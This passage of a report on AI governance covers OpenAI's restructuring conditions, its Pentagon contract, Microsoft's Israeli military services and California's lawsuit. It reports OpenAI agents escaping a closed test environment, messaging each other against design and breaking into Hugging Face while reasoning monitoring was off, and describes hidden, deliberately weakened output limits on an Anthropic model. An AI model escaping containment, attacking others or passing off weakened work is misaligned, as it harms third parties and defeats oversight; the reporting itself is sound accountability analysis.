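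*OpenAI Report Card* calls this the bare minimum and suggests it was a public relations move, because it came during the outcry over an intrusion by OpenAI's models into another company, Hugging Face. But OpenAI did more than the minimum in recruiting somebody new, since it could have met the condition by taking an existing director off the PBC's board. The deadline required OpenAI to choose someone by late October, and the outcry may explain why it chose a safety researcher.

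Nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still serve on the PBC's board. By Not For Private Gain's count, six of those nine have business ties to OpenAI or its market: Altman, Taylor, D'Angelo, Ogunlesi, Vélez and Vince. Obsolete counted four out of eight when the deal closed. The condition that most PBC directors be independent has therefore become harder to meet, unless the board itself decides who is independent, as the memorandum allows. *OpenAI Report Card* also cites evidence from Musk's lawsuit that Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo personally held shares in Cerebras, with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract about two months after the memorandum.

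The nonprofit's control over who sits on the PBC's board may have weakened slightly. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. If all of it was for new shares, the nonprofit's stake fell from 26% to 22.3%, according to Not For Private Gain. Other shareholders would then need about 86% of the shares the nonprofit doesn't own to remove a director against its wishes, down from 90%. A stock-market listing, which OpenAI expects in 2027, could dilute the stake further. The campaign wants OpenAI to confirm that the nonprofit's special shares and the SSC's contract will survive the listing.

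### The missing report and the missing staff

The most natural reading of paragraph 17 is that the PBC's first public report was due by late October 2026, a year after the restructuring. Not For Private Gain found no report in September, and none seems to have appeared by early December. OpenAI might argue that it has until the end of the calendar year.

A report published on time might not have revealed much either. Alnoor Ebrahim of The Fletcher School at Tufts University points out that a PBC's board decides for itself how to weigh the interests of society and shareholders. The same board will decide what counts as progress toward the mission. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to answer specific questions in the report, including what counts as a "safety and security" decision, how often the SSC has intervened, and how much money and staff the committee has.

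The nonprofit may have no staff who help the SSC oversee the PBC. It made its first full-time hires in March 2026, five months after the restructuring. The hires that OpenAI has announced work on grants and general operations, and Not For Private Gain found no evidence that anyone helps the SSC with oversight. In September the nonprofit also had no chief executive. The agreement on support for the nonprofit is private, so the PBC may have lent staff to the committee without announcing it. But when a lawyer at the Musk trial asked Taylor whether the nonprofit had safety researchers, he replied that the PBC "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Taylor chairs both boards, so his answer suggests that the directors may not see oversight as the nonprofit's main job.

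WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reported in March that the nonprofit would give away $1 billion over the next year, after granting only $7.6 million in 2024. By December it had approved $1 billion and paid out several hundred million, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. None of the restructuring conditions required even this pace, which is slow for a charity of this size. The $1 billion is 0.6% of the foundation's interest in OpenAI, which was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). A private foundation would have to spend about 5% a year.

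### Two delayed models

The best evidence that the safety conditions have had any effect is Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. He said the SSC had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more information had delayed others, and that the company had not pushed back. As the committee's chair, he has an interest in showing it works. But he was speaking under oath, and formal requests would have left records that could contradict him.

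OpenAI has not published which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The SSC is older than the restructuring, so if both requests came before October 2025, the conditions cannot have caused them. The requests would still help an enforcer, because the committee's approval right depends on its earlier practice, and they would show that it had withheld approval before.

Kolter also mentioned requests, which OpenAI seems to have agreed to. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what would happen if the committee ordered a delay and the company's managers refused.

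### The Hugging Face intrusion

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to be closed. The models escaped onto the internet, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and copied private code. About 1,200 *agents*, copies of the models working on separate tasks, had been exchanging messages although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

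Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI had realised that its own models were responsible. OpenAI said publicly on 21 July that they were. Many news outlets said the models had gone rogue. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who objected to the word "rogue" because the models were pursuing a task that OpenAI had given them. If she is right, the important failures were in how people set up and supervised the tests, and the restructuring conditions were supposed to improve that.

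OpenAI's staff had several chances to intervene. By 26 May one team had noticed that models were reaching the internet. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company repaired it and resumed testing three days later. OpenAI's system for monitoring its models' reasoning was not running on these tests. OpenAI described its findings and planned fixes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and in a technical report. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, quote OpenAI's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

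It is not publicly known whether anyone told the SSC about these signals, but the committee probably had the authority to act on them. It oversees how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them, and it can require safety measures, so it could have insisted on monitoring or called for the tests to stop. Its power to halt a release would not have helped, because the model that did most of the damage was unreleased and still in testing. The committee is made up of part-time directors and has no staff of its own, so it depends on managers to tell it when something has gone wrong.

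Paragraph 8 may not have applied, because it binds only directors. Employees seem to have made the decisions to keep testing, and perhaps no director ever had to choose between the mission and profit. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with this paragraph, partly because of the intrusion. The public evidence for that rating is thin, because carelessness is not the same as putting profit first, and proving that OpenAI put profit first would take internal records. Models that Anthropic and Meta were testing also got into other organisations' systems, but Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's incident the most serious. There is therefore no sign that the conditions made OpenAI safer than rivals without such an agreement.

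OpenAI gave the SSC oversight of the investigation that followed, and later fired members of its safety team who had been involved in that investigation. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that three former employees published a letter in October to answer allegations about their dismissal, and that OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement. It is unclear what the committee knew about the firings. *OpenAI Report Card* also counts the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, among the safety teams OpenAI has dissolved. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, explains that this claim comes from a *Financial Times* report and that OpenAI says the team still exists.

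OpenAI did make some sacrifices after the intrusion. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September. Denar.mk's *„ChatGPT“ го користат повеќе од 1,2 милијарди луѓе неделно* reports that OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra that autumn because the model too often went beyond its intended scope. In November four outside research organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, began the assessments described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

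The pause and the cancelled release are the kinds of decisions that paragraph 8 and the SSC are meant to encourage, but it is unclear whether the committee played any part in them. No restructuring condition required the outside assessments. OpenAI had other reasons to be careful, including the scandal, several government investigations and the coming share sale.

### Who can act on a breach

Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's original promise himself. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves, and he asked the court to undo the for-profit structure and redirect $150 billion to charity. In May 2026, after a three-week trial, a jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims (Ortutay, 2026, *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims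 against OpenAI*), so the court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk said he would appeal. The judge said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*), which suggests that an appeal would be difficult.

Musk lost his lawsuit, but outsiders learned more about OpenAI's governance from it than they had from the restructuring conditions. It produced Kolter's testimony about the delays, Taylor's description of the nonprofit and much of what critics know about the directors' investments.

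EyesOnOpenAI was already using evidence from the trial when it wrote to Bonta on 6 May, asking him to revisit the deal. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) summarises the letter, in which the coalition asked for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before the share sale and a review of whether the nonprofit's governance and OpenAI's compliance were good enough to protect those assets. It cited text messages between Altman and two Microsoft executives as a reason to doubt the board's independence. One coalition member, Orson Aguilar, also said there was growing evidence that OpenAI had withheld important facts from Bonta. If Bonta could prove that, he might have grounds to reopen the deal.

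Bonta does not appear to have agreed to either request, but his office announced in September that it was investigating the Hugging Face intrusion, and in November it sued OpenAI under consumer protection law. An attorney general decides which case to bring, although a coalition can give him evidence and make inaction embarrassing.

Federal officials have also demanded information from OpenAI. CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports that Senator Josh Hawley sent the company 16 questions in September and complained that it had "redacted many important details". In October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, ordered OpenAI and Anthropic to produce documents about safety incidents. These inquiries may uncover facts that would help prove a breach of the restructuring conditions, but neither Hawley nor the commission can enforce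 those conditions.

### What the written terms gave the critics

Paragraph 14 set a deadline and a result that critics could count. In July they could point out that OpenAI had added two directors without meeting the condition, and if it still had not met it by the end of October, it would have been plainly in breach. Paragraph 13 requires only the resources that the nonprofit "reasonably" needs, so critics who think the SSC is understaffed cannot say when OpenAI broke its promise or how many people it would have to hire to keep it.

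Dates may also help enforcers sue in time. Musk lost because the jury decided that he had missed the three-year deadline for his claims. With a duty that recurs every year, such as the public report, an enforcer can complain about the most recent breach.

Paragraph 8 gives critics a narrower standard than the mission does. They need to show only that directors considered money when deciding a safety question, rather than what would benefit all of humanity. Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* describes a memo from early December in which Brockman told staff that revenue would be OpenAI's "most important business metric" and that they should resist commercial pressures that got in the way of the mission. If OpenAI's directors put revenue first when deciding whether a model was safe to release, the memo could be evidence of a breach.

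The agreement also gives critics an official to complain to. Those who want to know what happened to the annual report can write to California's attorney general, whose office can raise the question at its quarterly meetings with senior PBC staff and sue if the staff have no good answer. But critics have no right to learn what OpenAI replied, and they can do little if the attorney general decides to wait.

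## What users and employees can win without a regulator

Users and employees don't need an attorney general to act against a company, because they can leave it. On 27 February 2026 OpenAI signed a contract to put its models on the classified networks of the US Department of Defense. Some users switched to a rival, and some OpenAI researchers publicly criticised the deal. By 2 March OpenAI had negotiated new limits on surveillance, though it is much less clear what those limits prevent.

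### Anthropic's refusal

OpenAI signed its agreement hours after Anthropic turned down a similar one. The Pentagon had been using Claude since March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers, and that September it began to insist on "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then offered to drop every restriction except two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

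Anthropic objected to the word "lawful" because US law permits practices such as agencies buying location records, browsing histories and financial data from commercial brokers without a warrant. An AI model could combine these records into a profile of almost anyone, which human analysts could never do for a whole population. *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that the law has not caught up with this capability. *The Atlantic* reported that this kind of purchased data was one of the main obstacles in the talks.

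Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on Friday 27 February to agree. When it did not, he announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology (Venable, *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns*, 2026). In March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries.

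Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court and got opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down the designation made under a law that covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". She found that this did not describe a company openly enforcing its contract terms, and that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that she doubted the Pentagon's stated fears partly because it had kept seeking work with Anthropic after designating it.

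On 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions but thought them irrelevant.

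The Pentagon can therefore still remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work. In October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

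### OpenAI's deal and the reaction

Sam Altman publicly supported Anthropic's two limits earlier in the week of the deadline. But he also contacted Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, a day after the Pentagon issued its ultimatum, and within 24 hours they had outlined a deal that accepted "all lawful use". The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract* cites the *New York Times* for this account.

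OpenAI defended its Pentagon contract as a way to calm a fight that could hurt the whole industry. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company announced three "red lines" that ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI also said that the contract had more guardrails than Anthropic's earlier one, and that it had asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms.

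Altman had endorsed the limits only days before and now claimed to have secured them, so critics only had to show that the published clauses fell short. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* that Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI on keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions, called the added restrictions "window dressing". Another researcher, Aidan McLaughlin, wrote that he did not think the deal was worth it, and his post drew nearly 500,000 views.

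Almost 500 employees of OpenAI and Google signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, according to Townhall. The letter shows that many of them cared about the limits, but it was not a judgment on OpenAI's contract, because OpenAI staff began signing before the company announced the deal.

Claude meanwhile passed ChatGPT to become the most downloaded free app in Apple's App Store for the first time. The ranking counts downloads, and some of the people who installed Claude may have been curious about a company in the news and kept ChatGPT as well. Some users canceled their ChatGPT accounts, but the ranking doesn't measure how many, or how much they had been paying.

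OpenAI's managers may not have waited for those figures, since boycotted companies' concessions are more closely linked to press coverage than to falls in share price. Altman went back to Michael to rework the contract, according to sources quoted in Axios' *Scoop*, and told staff that the original announcement "looked opportunistic and sloppy". That admission and the timing make pressure from users and staff the most likely cause of the amendment.

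The Pentagon also had reasons to agree. It had just expelled one supplier and could not easily do without the replacement, and it was assuring the public that it had no wish to spy on Americans. A Pentagon official told Axios that the new wording proved the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". If the Pentagon believed that, it gave up little by accepting the amendment.

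### The wording before and after

OpenAI published some of the original clauses on 28 February and the added ones on 2 March.

| Subject | Published on 28 February | Added on 2 March | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of their private information, as consistent with the laws the contract lists | No intentional use for domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" | Surveillance that the government calls incidental |
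| Purchased data | Nothing specific | The Pentagon "understands" the limit to cover deliberate tracking with purchased personal data | What counts as tracking, surveillance or monitoring |
| Intelligence agencies | Their work must follow listed laws and have a foreign intelligence purpose | The Pentagon "affirmed" that agencies such as the NSA will not use the service without a new agreement | Whether the contract itself contains this |
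| Autonomous weapons | OpenAI's system will not independently direct them where law or policy requires human control | Nothing | What happens if the Pentagon changes its policy |

The word "intentionally" matters because of how US intelligence agencies have used similar words. An agency that targets a foreigner abroad also collects messages from Americans who write to him. It calls this *incidental* collection and treats it as legal, although it may then store and search the messages. In 2013 the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, told a Senate hearing that the National Security Agency (NSA) did not "wittingly" collect data on millions of Americans. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked soon showed that it collected such data routinely. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI called the caveat about intent a "get out of jail free card" in The Intercept's *OpenAI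 on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026).

"Consistent with applicable laws" could mean that the contract bans all domestic surveillance and that the ban fits existing law. It could also mean that the contract bans only the surveillance that existing law forbids, in which case the clause adds nothing. The sentence on purchased data supports the first reading, since buying such data is generally legal and the Pentagon would have had no reason to mention it in a ban on illegal conduct.

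However, that sentence is also weak, because it records what the Pentagon "understands" instead of prohibiting the practice. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubts that the Pentagon would consider using a model to compile dossiers from commercial databases "surveillance". Carson isn't neutral, since he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but government lawyers have made narrower distinctions than this one.

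Before the amendment, OpenAI's staff had given conflicting accounts of whether the Pentagon could use purchased data. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* reports that Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, said the agreement did not permit the analysis of bulk data bought from brokers. Katrina Mulligan, who runs the company's national security partnerships, said the Pentagon had no legal authority to do it. But the Defense Intelligence Agency had already bought Americans' location data, and the Pentagon had told Senator Ron Wyden that its lawyers approved. Mulligan also said that OpenAI "can't protect against" an agency buying commercial datasets. The amendment therefore improved the agreement at least by naming the practice. *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called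 the amendment a significant improvement but noted that it did nothing about autonomous weapons.

On weapons, OpenAI says the contract fixes the relevant laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes cannot loosen the limits. The published text only partly supports this, because it gives a date for the Pentagon directive that requires weapons testing but not for the "Department policy" that determines when a human must be in control. Bullock thought the contract seemed to hold the Pentagon to existing surveillance law but not to its existing weapons policy. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* argues more broadly that contracts do not usually fix the law as it stood at signing.

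### Controls in the software

OpenAI relies on more than the contract's wording. Its models run only in the cloud, not on drones or other devices, and it says it keeps full control of the software that screens requests. Engineers with security clearances work alongside the military. Barak thought Anthropic had expected too much from contract language, because the Pentagon would always have some freedom to interpret it.

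A filter is a useful safeguard because it blocks a request at once, and nobody has to win a lawsuit first. But cloud software can still help people choose targets. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that US forces used Claude for "target identification" in Iran, even after Hegseth's ban. OpenAI's contract also allows all lawful purposes, so it is unclear what happens if the company's filter blocks something lawful.

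The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes that question more urgent. If training Claude to refuse tasks counts as manipulating it, the Pentagon could describe OpenAI's filters the same way. OpenAI would be safer than Anthropic if its contract clearly permits the filters, but it has not published the clause that would permit them.

### A contract that outsiders cannot read

On 3 March Axios reported that the two sides had agreed on the new language but had not formally signed it. In September an OpenAI spokesperson told The Intercept that the company's three red lines were "reflected in our signed agreement". This probably means the amendment is in force, but the spokesperson did not quote its wording, and no signed copy is public.

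OpenAI says government rules prevent it from publishing the full contract because the contract covers a classified system. When a user on X asked for the relevant terms, Mulligan replied, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you." The Intercept also quotes Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, who said that only releasing the contract could settle what it meant. A definition or exception elsewhere in the contract could weaken any clause OpenAI has quoted.

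The Intercept sued for the military's AI contracts under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of the OpenAI document dated 27 February, so readers can't tell whether it describes strong or weak controls. The document also predates the amendment, so even an unredacted copy would not contain the new surveillance language.

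Another released document called for OpenAI to provide models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said this was an early draft and that it had rejected the wording. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours, after reporters had contacted OpenAI. The government later promised the correct document but gave no date, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). OpenAI's account may well be correct, but if the government's own lawyer could not tell which version was final, OpenAI's users could not have known either.

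Even if critics had the contract's text, they could not enforce it. The contract limits what the Pentagon may do, and OpenAI is the party that could complain of a breach. OpenAI says it could terminate the agreement, but Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in government procurement law at George Washington University, says contractors usually cannot end a government contract just because the government broke it. OpenAI may have negotiated a broader right to terminate, but it would have to use that right against a customer that had just blacklisted its main rival.

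In July OpenAI published principles for its national security work, after listening sessions with staff and advice from an outside expert, David Kris. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) repeats the three red lines and applies them to the Pentagon contract. The principles give employees a written standard to quote, but OpenAI can rewrite them.

### Should a contractor set the limits?

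The Pentagon objects that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide how to use lawful tools of war. Michael repeated this objection on television on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him complaining that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management" and weapons development. Those restrictions are far broader than the two limits Anthropic says it insisted on, and he may have been referring to the older usage policy.

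Altman partly agrees with the Pentagon. He said he was terrified of a world in which AI companies act as if they had more power than the government. Some critics of military AI also dislike leaving decisions about warfare to companies. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that private corporations were gaining power over choices that belong to states.

The objection is serious, because voters cannot remove Amodei, and an officer who depends on a model needs to know when it will refuse. But a supplier that turns down a job does not set policy if the buyer can go elsewhere, and the Pentagon had another supplier the same day. The objection would be stronger if all the frontier developers had refused together, as Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton School wished they had. The government would then have had no other source for the most capable models, and a few executives would have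 been deciding what its military could do.

Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who supported the amended terms, said the public should not have to rely on trust in AI companies or intelligence agencies. He wanted democratic decisions on these gaps before the agencies got access. OpenAI has also said it supports legislation on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

### Anthropic's hidden limits

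Anthropic faced criticism in June 2026 for placing hidden limits on some uses of its model Claude Fable 5. It apologised and made the limits visible.

The dispute was about openness with users, a principle Anthropic had already put in writing. Under the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, the model should tell people what it cannot help with so they can look for help elsewhere, and it should not pass off deliberately weakened work as its best. A hidden limit is hard to reconcile with either rule, so Anthropic could not defend the concealment, even though it could defend having limits.

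When a limit is visible, users can choose another model and researchers can allow for the limit when interpreting tests. But the limit remains, and Anthropic still decides which uses to restrict and could add another limit without announcing it. Users would struggle to notice, because a deliberately weakened answer can look like an ordinary mistake. To find such a limit, someone would have to compare many answers on restricted and unrestricted tasks, and even then might not be able to tell whether the model was restricted or lacked the ability.

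### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft's critics had to show how the Israeli military was using the company's technology before they could appeal to a principle. In May 2025, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that the military used its technology to harm people in Gaza. On 6 August, the *Guardian*, working with the magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Microsoft then hired an outside law firm to investigate.

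Current and former employees in the group No Azure for Apartheid had been protesting for more than a year. In late August some of them occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and the company fired several of the protesters. On 25 September Smith told staff that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the *Guardian*'s report and that Microsoft had disabled certain services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The reason he gave was that Microsoft's standard terms of service prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

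Smith credited the newspaper, not the protesters. Microsoft had dismissed some of the protesters, which gave him a reason to deny them credit, but the reporting clearly supplied information they lacked. The journalists had sources inside the Israeli military and could describe what the customer's data was. Microsoft said its privacy commitments kept it from looking at that data, so its investigators worked from business records such as bills and internal messages.

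The protesters wanted Microsoft to end all its contracts with the Israeli military, but it kept the others. The decision may not have ended the surveillance either. The *Guardian* reported that Unit 8200 had moved its data off Microsoft's servers within days of the August article and planned to use Amazon's cloud. Microsoft stopped supplying the service, but another company could take over the work.

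### Fast results that are hard to check

The three companies gave way under different kinds of pressure, but all of them kept control of what happened next.

| | OpenAI's contract | Claude Fable 5 | Microsoft's services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | Limits that Altman had just endorsed | Openness about what a model will not do | A ban on mass surveillance in Microsoft's own terms |
| Who could leave | Users within minutes, researchers more slowly | Users and business customers | Staff, and business customers at high cost |
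| Rival standing ready | Anthropic for the users | OpenAI and Google | Other cloud companies, for protesters' employers and for Unit 8200 |
| Place on the ladder | A contract, but one the critics cannot enforce | A policy the company can change | A decision the company can reverse, under a contract only it can enforce |

OpenAI announced its amendment in three days. It already had the disputed clauses and needed only one other party's consent to add to them. Microsoft took seven weeks to act, as it first had to find out what its customer was doing. Anthropic needed nobody's consent to disclose limits it had set itself. By comparison, California's attorney general investigated OpenAI for a year and a half before reaching an agreement.

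A rival developer can strengthen either side of such a dispute. OpenAI's users had more power because Claude was a good substitute that they could install in a minute. The Pentagon had more power over Anthropic because OpenAI was ready to replace it, and Google and xAI soon signed agreements for classified networks as well. Anthropic survived its refusal and went public in November at almost $2 trillion, with one designation still in force. But the refusal did not keep frontier models out of the uses Anthropic objected to, except where OpenAI's restrictions or similar ones work in practice.

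Speed also has a drawback. Users pay attention for only a few days, so a company has an incentive to offer something it can announce in that time. It can add a sentence to a contract that quickly, but an inspection system takes months to design. Users then stop paying attention before anyone can learn whether the sentence changed anything. The Intercept obtained the contract documents in September, six months after the original protest.

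Some OpenAI employees and outside analysts asked for independent lawyers to read the whole secret contract and tell concerned staff what it allowed. Lawyers with security clearances could have done this without publishing classified terms. Staff were in a good position to insist on it in the first week of March, when OpenAI most needed them to believe that the new clauses were real.

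## How law makes public safety promises enforceable

OpenAI's users cannot enforce its Pentagon contract because they never signed it, but a company's public description of its safety practices can have legal force without a signature. If the description is false, a state can sue the company for deception. Since January 2026, California has also required the largest AI developers to publish a safety policy and follow it.

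### Nike's answer to its critics

In the 1990s, press reports accused the Asian factories that made Nike's shoes of paying less than the minimum wage, forcing people to work overtime and exposing them to abuse and toxic chemicals. Nike replied in public statements, advertisements and letters. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nike Can’t Just Say It, Court Rules*, the company claimed that workers were paid in line with local law, earned twice the minimum wage on average, and got free meals and health care.

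Marc Kasky, a San Franciscan who had read about the factories in the *New York Times*, sued Nike under California's unfair competition and false advertising laws. He did not have to show that he had lost anything, because California then let anyone bring such a case on behalf of the public.

Nike argued that it was taking part in a public debate and that the First Amendment protected what it said. A trial court and an appeals court agreed, but the California Supreme Court reversed them by four votes to three on 2 May 2002, as FIRE's *NIKE, INC., et al. v. MARC KASKY* recounts. The majority treated Nike's answers as commercial speech because a seller had addressed its customers and made factual claims about its own operations to sell its products. Proskauer's *Kasky v. Nike, Inc* (2003) quotes this test. A state can punish commercial speech that is false or misleading, so a company now took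 a legal risk when it answered its critics with factual claims it had not checked.

The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it in June 2003 without deciding the free speech question. That September, Nike settled by paying $1.5 million to the Fair Labor Association, a group that monitors factories. The Los Angeles Times' *Nike Settles Lawsuit Over Labor Claims* put Nike's annual revenue at $10.7 billion, so the settlement equaled about 75 minutes of sales. The case never went to trial, so no court decided whether Nike's statements were false.

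The California ruling survived, but Kasky could not bring the same case today. In 2004, California's voters limited private suits under these laws to people who have lost money or property. A campaigner who discovers that an AI developer made a false safety claim therefore usually needs the attorney general to sue, which the attorney general can do without showing that anyone lost money.

### California's case against OpenAI

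On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI's nonprofit and its public benefit corporation over the Hugging Face intrusion and similar incidents. He relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on a section of the Civil Code that lets public officials act against a public nuisance. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the suit as the first by any state over the cyberattacks.

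The deception claim concerns OpenAI's public statements about its testing. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, monitored its models robustly, and tested them in sandboxes (closed environments) strong enough to prevent damage outside. Bonta alleges that these assurances were misleading because OpenAI broke its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped.

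OpenAI has conceded some of the underlying facts. Its models did escape, and NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company admitted not monitoring its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. The state also says OpenAI told officials it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, more than the company has published. A court would still have to decide whether OpenAI's statements were false when it made them and whether they were likely to mislead people.

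The exact wording will matter, because a judge may treat "robust" as an opinion that can't be disproved, while server logs could disprove a claim of constant oversight. OpenAI may also argue, as Nike did, that it was contributing to a debate rather than selling anything. That argument is more plausible for a blog post about research than for a shoe advertisement. But many of OpenAI's customers are businesses that care whether a supplier is safe, and Nike's letters to critics weren't ordinary advertisements either.

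According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. This reply answers the nuisance claim, which concerns how dangerous the testing was, better than it answers the deception claim. If Anthropic's and Meta's models also got out, such models are evidently hard to contain. If the allegation is true, that difficulty would make OpenAI's telling the public that the tests were under strict control less excusable.

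Bonta wants the court to order safer testing, impose civil penalties and make OpenAI give up profits from the conduct. The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and the total can be large. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 per violation. An injunction might matter more to OpenAI's critics. If a judge ordered OpenAI to monitor every test, the company could no longer drop the practice when it became inconvenient.

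The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* notes that no court has tested these allegations. In early December, the case was less than three weeks old. Bonta had served OpenAI with a subpoena in September, and he alleges in the complaint that the company responded with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If the case goes ahead, Bonta can ask the judge to order the company to hand over records.

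OpenAI has continued to make public statements about safety since the suit. Two days after Bonta filed it, the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, a new description of how it contains and monitors its models. An attorney general can check those statements against the company's practice too.

Other states are considering similar claims. In August a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The states warned in their letter, quoted in City & State Pennsylvania (2026), that the company might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) followed the letter with a subpoena. The Florida Attorney General had already accused OpenAI, in a suit filed in June, of falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe.

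In October, the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, which could lead to a case under the federal ban on deceptive practices. The commission usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over its privacy promises and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating it.

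### A statute that holds a developer to its own policy

Deception law has two gaps. A company can avoid it by saying nothing, and a company that breaks a promise may not have lied when it made it. Suppose Northmoor, the invented developer, announces in January that it will test every model, and means it. If it skips a test in June to save money, its January statement was still honest.

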